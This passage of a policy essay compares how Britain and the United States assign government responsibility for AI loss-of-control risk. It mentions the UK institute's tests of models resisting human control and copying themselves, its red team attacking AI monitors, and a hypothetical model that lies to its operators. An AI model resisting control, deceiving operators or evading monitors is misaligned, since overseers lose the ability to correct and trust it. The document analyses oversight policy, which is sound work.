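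The decision came from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". His government had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce earlier in 2023, which grew into the institute. It also hosted the first global summit on AI safety. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute, had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

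The UK's AI Security Institute responded to doubts about loss of control by running experiments. In an early statement, it wrote that if people worry that models "might resist human control", then "let's measure that risk". Its research agenda put autonomous systems alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control and tracks how well models do on simplified tasks in AI research and in copying themselves to other computers. In July 2026, the institute's "Control Red Team" published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

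A government therefore does not need an existing agency to work on loss of control, so the strict form of the argument fails. A looser form still holds, because Britain created an office, assigned it the subject and funded it, and the work followed. The United States created an institute in the same month and hired Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, but gave it less money and, for its first year, no instruction to test for autonomy.

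The reasons the two governments chose differently are less certain. POLITICO reported in 2023 that researchers focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. If so, the beliefs of a few advisers may have mattered more than how the government was organized. A British prime minister with a majority can also fund a new office more easily than a US president, who has to bargain with Congress. Both points suggest that the lack of an American office was a result of politics, though that doesn't make it unimportant.

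Britain hasn't fully solved the problem either, because its institute has no regulatory power and could do little more than warn a company about a model that resists control.

### The danger of the wrong owner

If an agency tends to shape a risk to fit its mission, assigning AI loss-of-control risk to the existing department with the closest mission could do harm.

The first official sponsor of work on loss of control was a nonproliferation office. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned the Gladstone report, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told GZERO Media that experts on weapons of mass destruction from across the government had tested the recommendations in workshops. The report described the dangers of AI as similar to those of such weapons. This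 is some evidence for the prediction that loss of control would enter government through a related mission and take on its language. The distortion was mild here, since the report still treated loss of control as one of its two main risks.

A cyber agency might do worse, because its tests would flag the wrong models. A benchmark of hacking ability would pass a model that hacks poorly but lies to its operators, and flag one that hacks well but reliably stops when told to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* recommends analyzing misuse and control separately for this kind of reason. Misuse begins with a person outside the AI system, while loss of control arises within it.

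Ting's model of how legislators divide tasks also suggests that if one agency handled both cyberattacks and loss of control, its staff could put most of their effort into the job whose successes are easy to count, such as repaired software. Congress could limit this by giving loss of control its own budget line and annual report, as it did for the Pentagon's chemical and biological program.

ControlAI, a campaign group that opposes superintelligence, asked for a new, powerful, independent AI security agency outside the Commerce Department in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025). *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, is mostly about winning the AI race, but it also criticizes the lack of a statutory basis and proper funding for the Commerce center and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. The two groups want very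 different things from the government, but both object to leaving this work with offices that the next secretary could close.

In an emergency, a poorly suited agency would still be better than none. The greater risk may come in quieter times, if members of Congress see that an agency is assigned to loss of control and stop asking who is studying it.
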